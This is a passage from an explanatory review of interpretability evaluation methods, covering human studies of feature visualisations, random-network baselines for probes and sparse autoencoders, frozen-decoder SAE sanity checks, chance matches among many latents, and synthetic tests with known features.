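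People were right 68% of the time after studying feature visualisations, and 60% of the time with no reference pictures, probably because they could often guess correctly from whether the main object in a photograph was covered. Simpler aids, such as ordinary photographs that activate the unit strongly, gave 66 to 67%. The visualisations therefore improved accuracy by eight percentage points, but photographs provided almost all of the same benefit.

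*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) compared nine image networks using more than 1,900 participants. Participants studied examples of images that did and didn't activate a unit, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The networks differed greatly in size and amount of training data, but neither larger size nor more data made the units easier to interpret, contrary to the hope that better networks would also be easier to understand.

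Oikarinen and colleagues class the score in this second experiment as close to AUC, which is the chance that an activating input ranks above a non-activating one. AUC failed the extra labels test, and the score in this experiment could have the same problem. A participant who believes that a dog unit detects animals will still choose correctly whenever the other image is of a car. The percentages therefore probably overstate how well people understand single units. The comparison between networks is more reliable because all nine faced the same kind of task, although a network with more selective units could still fail to score higher for it.

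The remedy is to have people judge weakly activating and inactive images too, but this takes many ratings, because for a rare concept nearly every image is an uninformative "no". *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number needed. Raters see the informative images more often, and the score is weighted to correct for this, so an image that is ten times as likely to be chosen as in an even draw counts a tenth as much. Top-and-random sampling also favours the informative inputs, but it is biased because it leaves out the correction.

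*Beyond Top Activations* also accounts for careless or mistaken ratings. It uses a Bayesian calculation to combine the raters' answers with a prior estimate of whether the concept is in the image, which can come from SigLIP, a model that judges how well a caption fits a picture. According to the supplement, the resulting budget is three raters and 180 images per neuron, or about $2.20 per explanation. The expected error in the correlation is still around 20% with the SigLIP estimate and 25% without it. Errors of that size tend to average out when researchers compare two explanation methods over many neurons, but they are large when checking whether a particular label is right. At the same price, checking a million latents would cost $2.2 million.

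## Comparisons with networks whose weights are random

Showing what training contributed requires a random baseline, because an accurate explanation of a neuron with random weights would also pass a prediction test. The simplest baseline is a network with the same architecture whose weights are all random. If the method gives the same findings for both networks, those findings are not evidence of learning in the trained one.

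A comparison with a random network can't show that the trained network learned nothing, because a method can miss a real difference. The random network still receives the same text or images as the trained one, and its design still determines how numbers pass from layer to layer. Random weights remove only what came from training, so any findings that remain must come from the input, the design or the method.

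The standard reference for this kind of test is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which concerns the highlighted images on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of disappointments. The researchers replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could memorise but not use to classify new images. Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the answer, changed greatly in both tests, as they should. Maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same however many layers were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces the outlines in a picture without using a network. With two other methods, visual inspection was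 misleading. The bird in the photograph was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original.

### The dead salmon and the untrained BERT

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to track the photographs.

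The mistake was statistical. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the analysis tests each one. If a test gives a false alarm one time in twenty, 10,000 tests give about 500 false alarms. A correction for multiple comparisons prevents this by making the significance threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests.

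*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a similar demonstration with BERT, the language model behind the "illusion" of neuron 221, but this time all of BERT's weights were random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's activations in each layer. They then used two methods to look for traces of whether the review was positive or negative.

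1. They took the main directions along which each layer's activations vary and correlated each one with the positive or negative label. They marked every correlation that chance would produce less than one time in twenty, and deliberately made no correction.
2. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's activations, on each layer. It classified sentences that it had not been trained on better than guessing would.

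The researchers call this an easy case because a multiple-comparison correction removes it, but the correction removes only the correlations. If there were 260 of them, chance alone would put about 13 below the 0.05 threshold, and few if any would survive a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/260, or about 0.0002. The probe's success isn't due to chance, because a random network still turns "excellent" and "dreadful" into different activations, which a classifier can learn to tell apart. Unlike the salmon signals, which were noise, the difference the probe detects is real and was already in the reviews. It would be wrong to conclude that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

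The same paper compared probes on the standard trained BERT with probes on 100 copies that had random weights. On sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The later layers trended upward, though 1,000 sentences may be too few to confirm the trend. On parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were reliably better than the random copies.

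In a third experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and a probe on the output of the random layers accounted for about 38%. Probes on the trained model's last layers did clearly better than that. But because the embeddings are also learned in training, the comparison measures only what the trained layers add, not everything the model has learned about geography. Comparisons with "a random network" are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers specify which weights were random.

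### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Thomas Heap and three colleagues at the University of Bristol ran the comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and prepared five versions of each.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
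| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | trained | random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights |
| Fully re-randomised | random, matched in the same way | random, matched in the same way |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Noise control | new random numbers at every occurrence of a token | trained |

In the noise control, the word "tasks" enters the model as different numbers each time it occurs, so nothing in the activations identifies it as the same word. Explanations should therefore do no better than guessing. In the three random versions, every token has its own fixed list of numbers.

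Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on every layer of the smaller models and every fourth layer of the largest, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had activations (32,768 for Pythia-70M) and allowed 32 to be active at once. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, both to write the explanations and to do the fuzzing test. The score was AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5.

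In Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than the control was on common measures of how well an SAE reconstructs its layer's activations.

The gap between trained and random networks was clearest in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones. This is inconvenient because researchers tend to validate methods on small models and hope to apply them to large ones. A score that clearly separates trained from random networks at 70 million weights may not do so in a model a hundred times the size.

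Heap and colleagues don't know why this happens. Scores rose with model size in every version except the noise control. They suggest this is because larger models had larger SAEs in their design, so each latent covers a narrower part of the text and is easier to describe. But the results changed little when they varied SAE size eightfold on Pythia-160M, which counts somewhat against that idea. There may also be a ceiling effect, since scores close to the maximum have little room to differ.

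The main result held when the team trained the SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much text, and when they repeated the work on Pythia-70M with five random seeds. They also trained an SAE on Pythia-1B with only twice as many latents as the layer had activations and only four active at once. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the full-sized SAEs, but its explanations scored about the same. The score can therefore fail to detect a poor SAE as well as an untrained network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines this problem further by comparing SAEs with random baselines inside a trained model.

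The study covers one family of models, one explainer and 100 latents per SAE. It also relies on AUC, which failed Oikarinen and colleagues' extra labels test, so an explanation that is much too broad can still score well. Some of the explanations in the study's appendix are too broad in this way. In a fully re-randomised Pythia-6.9B, one latent's three strongest activations are on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Llama explained it as nouns for people or entities "having authority over something". Another latent responds to the letters "lat" in a *Los Angeles Times* web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov, and its explanation mentions people, organisations, time and concepts.

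These explanations clearly fit the tea-leaf critique, because the explainer wrote something grander when a simple, correct answer was available. But the trained model's sample has weak explanations too. One latent is active on parts of computer code and on an unreadable symbol, and its explanation is a long list of punctuation marks and grammatical words. When so many explanations are vague, similar average scores are less surprising. The scores may be similar as much because the test is lenient as because the networks are alike.

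### What the random networks lack

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried random weights in 2023, on a one-layer model. Their scores did separate the trained model from the random one, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the random model's latents responded to single tokens, such as "span" and "file", but the Anthropic team couldn't find sensible explanations for the others. Since a one-layer model is at the small end of the range, this result fits the pattern that the gap in scores narrows as models get larger.

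Heap and colleagues found the same kind of difference in much larger models when they stopped looking at average scores. They took the excerpts that activate a latent most and calculated the share of its total activation that falls on each distinct token. From these shares, p₁, p₂ and so on, they computed the entropy:

    H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Measured in bits, a latent active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent things that many words can express. In the random networks, entropy was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, so their latents stayed active on only one or a few tokens.

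In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, explanations got worse as a latent's activations spread over more tokens, which is to say as their entropy rose. The trained model showed a weaker form of this tendency, and some of its latents had both high entropy and high explanation scores. Those latents are the best evidence in the study that SAEs find something the model learned in training. High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, since the noise control had high entropy throughout.

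A trained network and a random one can have similar average scores even when their latents differ greatly, because single-token latents are the easiest to explain. Suppose that half of a trained model's latents respond to single tokens and score 0.90, while the other half respond to broader themes and score 0.85. Suppose also that 90% of a random network's latents respond to single tokens and score 0.90, while the other 10% make no sense and score 0.60. The averages are 0.875 and 0.87, although half of the trained model's latents have no counterpart in the random network.

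Heap and colleagues recognise that entropy is a crude measure of abstraction. A latent that activates on "buy", "buys", "bought" and "buying" can have an entropy of up to 2 without being at all abstract. A better measure would use facts about the input that no single word reveals, which board games provide.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a language model that had learned chess from 16 million human games, written as lists of moves such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". The model never received a picture of the board, but it predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, so it probably keeps track of the pieces. A good SAE should therefore have latents for facts such as "there is a knight on f3". Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 such facts.

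Karvonen and colleagues calculated the F1 score of the latent that best detects each fact. The SAE's coverage is the average of these scores over all the facts. If 100 positions have the knight on f3, and a latent is active in 76 of those and 4 others, its precision is 0.95, its recall is 0.76 and its F1 is 0.84. For a second measure, they selected latents with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 games and used them to reconstruct the board in 1,000 other games.

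Choosing the best of thousands of latents for each of 768 facts is bound to produce some lucky matches, so coverage means little without a baseline. According to Heap and colleagues' summary of the result, the trained chess model did considerably better than a baseline with random weights. A latent tied to one piece of text, such as "Nf3", can register that a knight moved to f3, but not whether the knight is still there twenty moves later, because that depends on the moves played since.

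Heap and colleagues doubt that chess is a good guide to language. They point out that most concepts in language are rare in any given text, and that this sparsity corresponds to meaning. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces at once) need not be rare. This difference may explain why random networks do so well on language, but it doesn't weaken the chess result. Random networks are a strong baseline for properties visible in single words but a weak one for properties that a model has to compute.

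Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the latents themselves. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and on a copy that kept the original embeddings but had random weights elsewhere. The two sets of SAEs accounted for similar shares of the variation in their models' activations, 75% and 71% on average. They then paired each latent with the latent in the other set whose activations correlated most with its own. After they discarded pairs that shared no word among their top five tokens or that mostly responded to punctuation or spaces, only about 1% of pairs remained. There was also little similarity between the two sets in how the directions of the paired latents were arranged.

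This difference is less decisive than it looks because the SAEs were lightly trained, on 100 million tokens, while EleutherAI used about 8 billion for its own. In other comparisons with these lightly trained SAEs, only 2 to 4% of pairs were left, against 20 to 30% for the better ones, so the 1% should be compared with 2 to 4%. A difference between two sets of latents also doesn't show that either set is meaningful. Two copies of the network with different random weights might have just as little in common, and comparing them would show how much of the difference is due to training.

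### Whether the SAE is describing the text

The main reply to the random-network results is that the SAE is correctly describing structure in the data. Text has a sparse structure because most words and topics are absent from most passages, and a random network may pass this structure on to the SAE.

The mathematics supports this for a single multiplication by a layer's weights. Let z be the list of features present in the input, most of them zero, and let the columns of D hold their directions. The activations x are then

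    x = D z + noise

and multiplying them by any weights W gives

    W x = (W D) z + W · noise

The features in z are the same and just as sparse, and only their directions have changed. In the two-neuron layer from earlier, French text gave (1, 0), code gave (−0.5, 0.87) and sports reporting gave (−0.5, −0.87). With the arbitrary weights

    W = |  0.6  −1.1 |
        |  0.9   0.4 |

they become (0.60, 0.90), (−1.26, −0.10) and (0.66, −0.80). These are still three arrows pointing in clearly different directions, so an SAE could find one latent for each. Training had no part in it.

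Real layers also apply a function such as ReLU, which this calculation leaves out. Heap and colleagues therefore made artificial data with 512 features packed into 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time, and passed it through a small random network. They used random noise with the same mean and spread as a control. SAEs could describe the artificial data far more sparsely than the noise before the network was applied, but the difference was much smaller afterwards, because the network's output was fairly sparse for both inputs. So a random network may create some of the sparse structure that an SAE finds, and that part would come from the network's design rather than from the text. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect is larger in language models.

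In their noise control, where tokens had no consistent embeddings, explanations did about as well as guessing, even though the layers were trained. Llama couldn't describe any structure the layers made out of the noise. So the part of the result that can be put into words depends on the text, as the reply maintains.

But very little of the text's structure needs to survive for this to work. In a network with random embeddings, "Tuesday" starts out no more similar to "Wednesday" than to "lasagne". The network mainly preserves which token is which. Saying that the SAE "describes the data" then means, for most latents, that it can detect when a particular word occurs.

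The reply does rebut the charge that the SAE finds features that aren't there. A latent for the word "tasks" in a random network responds to "tasks", so a short label that said so would be true. The brain activity detected in the dead salmon, by contrast, was not real. Heap and colleagues accept this and don't claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained models learn. Their early 2025 preprint was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, whereas the later title is about the metrics.

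Accepting this reply means conceding that a true label with a high score may reveal nothing about the model. Interpretability researchers want to know what a network has learned, and they can't find that out from a label that would fit a latent in any random network of the same design. One trained latent in Heap and colleagues' sample has the explanation "economic concepts, development, and business", and its strongest activations are on "Development" in names like Economic Development Authority. A random copy of the network could well have a latent for "Development" too. The explanation would count as evidence of learning if the latent were also active on passages about growth and trade that never use the word.

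The distinction matters more for a label such as "deception". A latent that is active on the words "lie" and "deceive" can show that a text mentions deception, as a word search would. This is not evidence that the model represents the concept of deception, let alone that it is deceiving anyone.

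## Comparisons with random features inside a trained network

A researcher who labels a latent "deception" is claiming that one direction in a model's activations has a particular meaning. One check is whether an arbitrary direction in the same model would have looked just as meaningful. Randomising the network can't test this, because it also removes everything the model learned. Researchers can instead keep the trained model and randomise the SAE.

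People found a theme in 82% of the random directions tested in BERT, so random directions are a stronger baseline than one might expect. If random directions do as well as a trained SAE, the SAE has added little to the structure already present in the activations, but the underlying model may still have learned a great deal.

### SAEs with one half frozen

Anton Korznikov, Andrey Galichin and colleagues made this comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model with 26 layers, and repeated most of the tests on Gemma's layer 19 and on layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3-8B. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents, 32 times the 2,304 numbers in a layer's activations, and the Llama SAEs had 131,072. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of web text. In the main comparison, about 160 latents were active at once.

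Alongside the ordinary SAEs, the team trained three restricted versions as baselines:

| Version | Encoder (when a latent is active) | Decoder (the direction it adds back) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | trained | trained |
| Frozen decoder | trained | random and fixed |
| Frozen encoder | random and fixed, apart from the activation threshold | trained |
| Soft-frozen decoder | trained | starts random and can move a limited distance |

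In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees.

Korznikov and colleagues devised this version after seeing that one SAE, trained normally, had nearly finished improving its reconstructions after 5% of the training steps, while most of its decoder directions were still close to where they had started. They suspected that SAEs learn mostly by making small adjustments to random directions, a pattern known as lazy training. If so, an SAE whose directions can't move far from their starting points should do almost as well as a normal one.

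None of the three baselines is a random SAE. Even with the decoder frozen, training adjusts about 170 million encoder weights (2,304 × 73,728), and those weights determine which texts activate each latent.

### Results on four measures

Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs the activations:

    explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

Explained variance is 1 for an SAE that copies its input perfectly and 0 for one that always returns the average. A fully trained JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, scored 0.85. The soft-frozen version scored 0.79, the frozen encoder 0.60 and the frozen decoder 0.58. The frozen encoder and frozen decoder versions each left more than two and a half times as much variance unexplained as the trained SAE.

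Random directions can do even this well because there are so many of them. The trained encoder can pick a different 160 out of 73,728 for every token, and a sum of 160 well-chosen directions can roughly reconstruct most activations.

To measure auto-interpretability, the team drew 200 random latents from each SAE and left out any that were almost never active. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote an explanation from up to 15 of a latent's strongest excerpts. It then used the explanation to sort 50 activating and 50 random non-activating excerpts, and the score was the share it sorted correctly. According to the abstract, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs scored 0.90.

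This is a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts. Oikarinen and colleagues found that such tests often fail to penalise explanations that are too broad. The main reason for the near tie, though, is that the score depends on when a latent is active, and a trained encoder determines this in the soft-frozen version, which scored 0.88. With the frozen encoder, where the activation patterns come from random weights, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

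The 30% still needs explaining. The team found themes such as kind words about people, future deadlines and the names of sports teams among the best latents from the frozen-encoder and soft-frozen SAEs. The frozen-encoder result resembles the BERT illusion, because a latent with random weights and a high threshold is active only on the texts furthest along one direction.

Sparse probing tests whether single latents correspond to known concepts, such as a person's profession, the sentiment of a product review or the language of a text. For each concept, the researchers picked the latent whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept, then trained a probe to predict the concept from that latent alone. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

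The fourth measure, causal editing, uses a benchmark called RAVEL. The SAE encodes the word "Paris" in a sentence such as "Paris is in France". A trained mask selects some latents and replaces their values with those for "Tokyo", and the decoder turns the result back into activations. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still output that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72.

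These headline figures come from more than one baseline. The full results for layer 12, using an SAE type called BatchTopK, look less like a tie:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
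| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The version that did best on probing was poor at editing, while editing worked best with a version that was mediocre at probing.

The team also ran significance tests, with three training runs per version, across both models, two SAE types and two ways of choosing the random directions. The trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With so few runs, the remaining comparisons don't establish that the versions are equal. Many of the significant differences are small. On layer 12, the frozen decoder, whose random directions never changed during training, still achieved 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing in single-latent probing (0.19 out of 0.22).

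The causal editing scores need more caution, because an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, the average of 0 for failing to change the intended fact and 1 for preserving the others. Every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma, and between 0.48 and 0.53 on Llama. These ties mostly suggest that none of the SAEs, trained or frozen, could edit these facts. Only layer 12 gives an informative comparison. There the trained SAE scored 0.22 above an edit that does nothing, the soft-frozen version 0.23, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder 0.05.

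The frozen decoder's weakness agrees with an earlier test by Makelov and colleagues. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites that test as a counterexample to the ties. The task was to change only a few latents to control how a model works out who receives something in a sentence about two people. An SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. Random directions seem to be a real handicap when the test is whether a latent's direction changes the output in a precise way.

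### How far a soft-frozen direction can reach

The soft-frozen version is the strongest evidence for the claim that SAEs do no better than random baselines, so it matters how random its directions are. Korznikov and colleagues argue that these directions can't line up with meaningful features. They calculate that in 2,304 dimensions, an arbitrary feature has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions.

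The calculation is right about exact alignment. A latent can't point exactly at a feature that lies outside the region it is allowed to reach. But it can turn towards the feature. Let s be the starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The latent can move to

    d = 0.8 s + 0.6 f

This direction also has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with the start is 0.8, as the rule requires, and its cosine with the feature is 0.6.

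Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so nearly every feature is almost perpendicular to nearly every starting direction. A soft-frozen latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, roughly 29 times the typical value for a random direction.

Several latents together can do better. Suppose that four of them turn towards the same feature from four unrelated starting points. Their sum is 2.4 f plus 0.8 times the four starting directions. Those starting directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so they partly average out and contribute a length of about 0.8 × √4 = 1.6. The cosine between the sum and the feature is

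    2.4 / √(2.4² + 1.6²) ≈ 0.83

That would use only four of the 160 places for active latents. The restriction allows soft-frozen SAEs to work this way, though they may not.

The team also tried tighter limits, which make it possible to see how much the freedom to move is worth. The table adds the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start, as the case where no movement is possible:

| Cosine a direction must keep with its start | Highest cosine with a feature at right angles | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
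|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the probing and editing scores fall as the minimum cosine similarity to each latent's starting direction rises from 0.80 to 0.95. This supports one of their claims, that an SAE can edit facts well even though no latent's direction gets close to a feature at right angles to where it started. But the largest drop comes when the last 18 degrees of movement are removed, with explained variance falling from 0.69 to 0.43 and editing from 0.68 to 0.56. Much of what the decoder learns seems to lie in the small movements that look negligible in the lazy-training account.

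Probing results barely change across the rows. This is expected because the probe uses the latents' activations, which the encoder produces, and the encoder was trainable in every row.

The team tried drawing the frozen decoder's directions either evenly from all possible directions or so that they varied in the same way as the model's real activations. They reported whichever version did better for each baseline, and for the frozen decoder that was usually the one fitted to the activations. Fitting raised explained variance on layer 12 from 0.43 to 0.57 but made little difference to probing, which rose from 0.67 to 0.69. Choosing the strongest form of a baseline is fair practice, but the fitted directions contain information about the trained model before the SAE is trained.

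### Finding a match among 73,728 latents

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing results to the number of latents. With tens or hundreds of thousands to choose from, some will correlate with any concept by chance. This selection effect could mislead any study that searches an SAE for a latent matching a concept, and its size is easy to estimate.

Suppose that a researcher has 300 answers from a model, half deceptive and half honest, and looks for a deception latent among 73,728 latents that have nothing to do with deception. If she counts every correlation with a p-value below 0.05, she should expect

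    0.05 × 73,728 ≈ 3,700

false discoveries. She will probably report only the best one, which will look much more impressive than a typical false discovery. Over n examples, the correlation of an unrelated latent varies around zero by about 1/√n, which is 0.058 here. If the latents are independent, the largest of m such correlations is about √(2 ln m) times as big:

    best chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln m / n) = √(2 × 11.2 / 300) ≈ 0.27

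For a latent that is active on half of the answers, this means being active on about 95 of the 150 deceptive answers and 55 of the 150 honest ones. Anyone who saw only this latent would think it was related to deception, and a figure in a paper could make that interpretation convincing with a label and a few well-chosen excerpts.

The estimate is rough because the normal approximation behind it works badly for latents active on only a handful of the examples. Latents also overlap, so 73,728 of them amount to fewer independent chances, but the estimate changes slowly with the number of latents, m, because m appears inside a logarithm. A tenth as many latents would still give 0.24.

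Using 3,000 examples lowers the highest correlation expected by chance to about 0.09. More data doesn't reduce the 3,700 false discoveries, because the correlation needed to reach the 0.05 significance threshold also falls as the number of examples grows. The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/73,728, so a latent would need a correlation of about 0.29 over 300 examples to pass.

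However, this kind of luck can't explain the frozen SAEs' probing scores if the probes were tested, as is usual, on examples that weren't used to choose or train them. On new examples, an unrelated latent's accuracy returns to 50%. The frozen encoder scored 64%, so the latents it supplied must carry information about the concepts.

They can do so because the model has already arranged its activations by topic, language and so on. A random direction lands near a concept's direction only by luck. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given concept's direction would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with it. But a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, which makes the space effectively smaller. In 50 dimensions, the closest of the same number of random directions would have a cosine of about 0.6. A latent found this way would keep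 predicting the concept in new text. It would be a real but imprecise detector of something the model represents, even though the SAE's training played no part in finding it.

A latent that matched 300 examples by accident will fail the next time someone relies on its label, but a random direction that happens to lie near the concept's direction will keep working. Even then, a probe trained directly on the concept might well have worked better.

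### SAEs in which nothing is trained

Paulo and colleagues had already built a fully random SAE as a control for their explanation pipeline. It had 131,072 encoder directions drawn evenly at random, a decoder that reused the same directions, and a rule that kept the 50 largest activations. No part of it was trained. They ran it on Gemma 2 9B, a larger relative of the model in the frozen-SAE study. As a second control, they shuffled the explanations of a trained SAE, so that each latent received one written for another. These are the median scores, where guessing gives 0.5:

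| | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE, 131,072 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Most active neurons (32 per token) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Random SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The shuffled explanations did no better than guessing, so the scores depend on matching each explanation to the right latent. Huang and colleagues found the same with neurons. The random SAE did slightly better than the shuffled explanations, which fits the idea that some random directions in a trained model correspond to a theme. But on both tests its improvement over guessing was less than a fifth of the trained SAE's.

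The soft-frozen SAE, by contrast, achieved 95% of its trained counterpart's improvement on a similar detection test. The obvious reason for the difference is that only one of the two baselines has a trained encoder. The studies also used different models, explainers and ways of choosing excerpts. Paulo and colleagues tested explanations on activating excerpts spread evenly from the weakest to the strongest, and even their trained SAEs scored well below 0.90.

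They also tested how latents affect the model's output. They increased one latent's activation, had the model generate up to eight more tokens, and had a second language model estimate how much more likely the latent's explanation was given the altered text than given normal text. The explanations for this test were based on the words that the latent made more likely, rather than on the usual activating excerpts.

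If a latent is turned up far enough, the model will repeat the same few words whatever the latent represents, and that output is very easy to explain. To compare trained and random latents fairly, the team therefore adjusted how far it turned up each one so that all of them shifted the model's next-word probabilities by the same amount.

The effects of trained latents were easier to explain than those of random ones, especially when the push was stronger. Random latents had uninterpretable effects even in the late layers, where trained latents scored best. This is good evidence that training an SAE finds directions with a special role in the model. The test used single latents, as people do when steering. RAVEL uses a trained mask that can combine many latents, so a good RAVEL score doesn't require any one of them to have a clear effect.

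The same experiment also showed that the usual auto-interpretability score can miss a latent's effect on the model's output. One latent made the model write words to do with reputation, but its explanation based on activating text had a detection score of only 0.6. On average, the effects of latents with low fuzzing scores were slightly more explainable than those of latents with high scores. Comparing only when latents are active can therefore miss some differences between trained and random latents.

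Two later studies included fully random dictionaries as controls, and the trained SAE did better in both. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to find matching items in formal mathematics, computer code and biomedical vocabularies. The researchers committed in advance to dropping the claim in their title if random latents did about as well on at least half of 16 comparisons. The SAE did significantly better in 16 of 17 and tied in the other. The random dictionary was not perfectly matched to the SAE, because it used one threshold for all its latents, and 11% of them were never active on the sample used to set it. A better-adjusted random dictionary might have come closer to the SAE.

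*SAE-Audit* (2026) used SAE latents to check a language model's predictions about clinical trials. It compared them with an equal number of random directions, which scored lower on every measure, by anywhere from a slight amount to more than half.

### From a verdict on SAEs to a verdict on the metrics

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the frozen-SAE study, concluded in its February 2026 abstract that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". Its abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, reports the same three pairs of scores from real models but concludes instead that current evaluation metrics "are insufficient to certify" that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

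The new conclusion fits the evidence much better. If an SAE with fixed random directions scores 0.69 on probing and a trained one scores 0.72, a score of about 0.7 is not proof that the directions are meaningful. Concluding that the trained directions are meaningless would require random ones to do as well on tests that depend on the directions, but with a completely frozen decoder, the random ones did worse at reconstruction and causal editing.

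The original claim also rested partly on an experiment with artificial data whose true features were known, and that evidence has to be judged separately. For real models, the scores are better evidence that a latent responds to a recognisable kind of text than that the model uses its decoder direction. A label such as "sports teams" is accurate if the latent responds to text about sports teams, but someone who turns the latent up and expects the model to talk about sport also needs the model to use that direction.

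*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) loses this distinction when it cites the result as a finding that "random-feature baselines match trained SAEs" on interpretability, probing and editing. Readers could easily take that to mean an SAE made entirely of random numbers, but the fully random SAE that Paulo and colleagues built had a median detection score of 0.54.

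## Tests with known answers, and the theory of why several explanations can fit

Nobody has a list of the features inside a real language model, so researchers can't check whether the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are correct. They can do this with artificial data, because they choose its features themselves.

Korznikov and colleagues included such a test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the study with the frozen baselines. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs on these data. Each SAE had 3,200 latents with about 20 active at once, so its size and sparsity matched the data. They counted a true feature as found if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

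In the first version of the data, all features were equally common. The TopK design, which keeps exactly 20 latents for every input, found 99.9% of them. The other three designs found almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 features. It differs from TopK mainly in fixing the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs instead of the number for each input. The team suggests that TopK's stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's success proves that nearly all the features could be found in these data.

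In the second version, feature frequencies had a long tail, as they seem to in real models. The most common features were active in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features, while the other three found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

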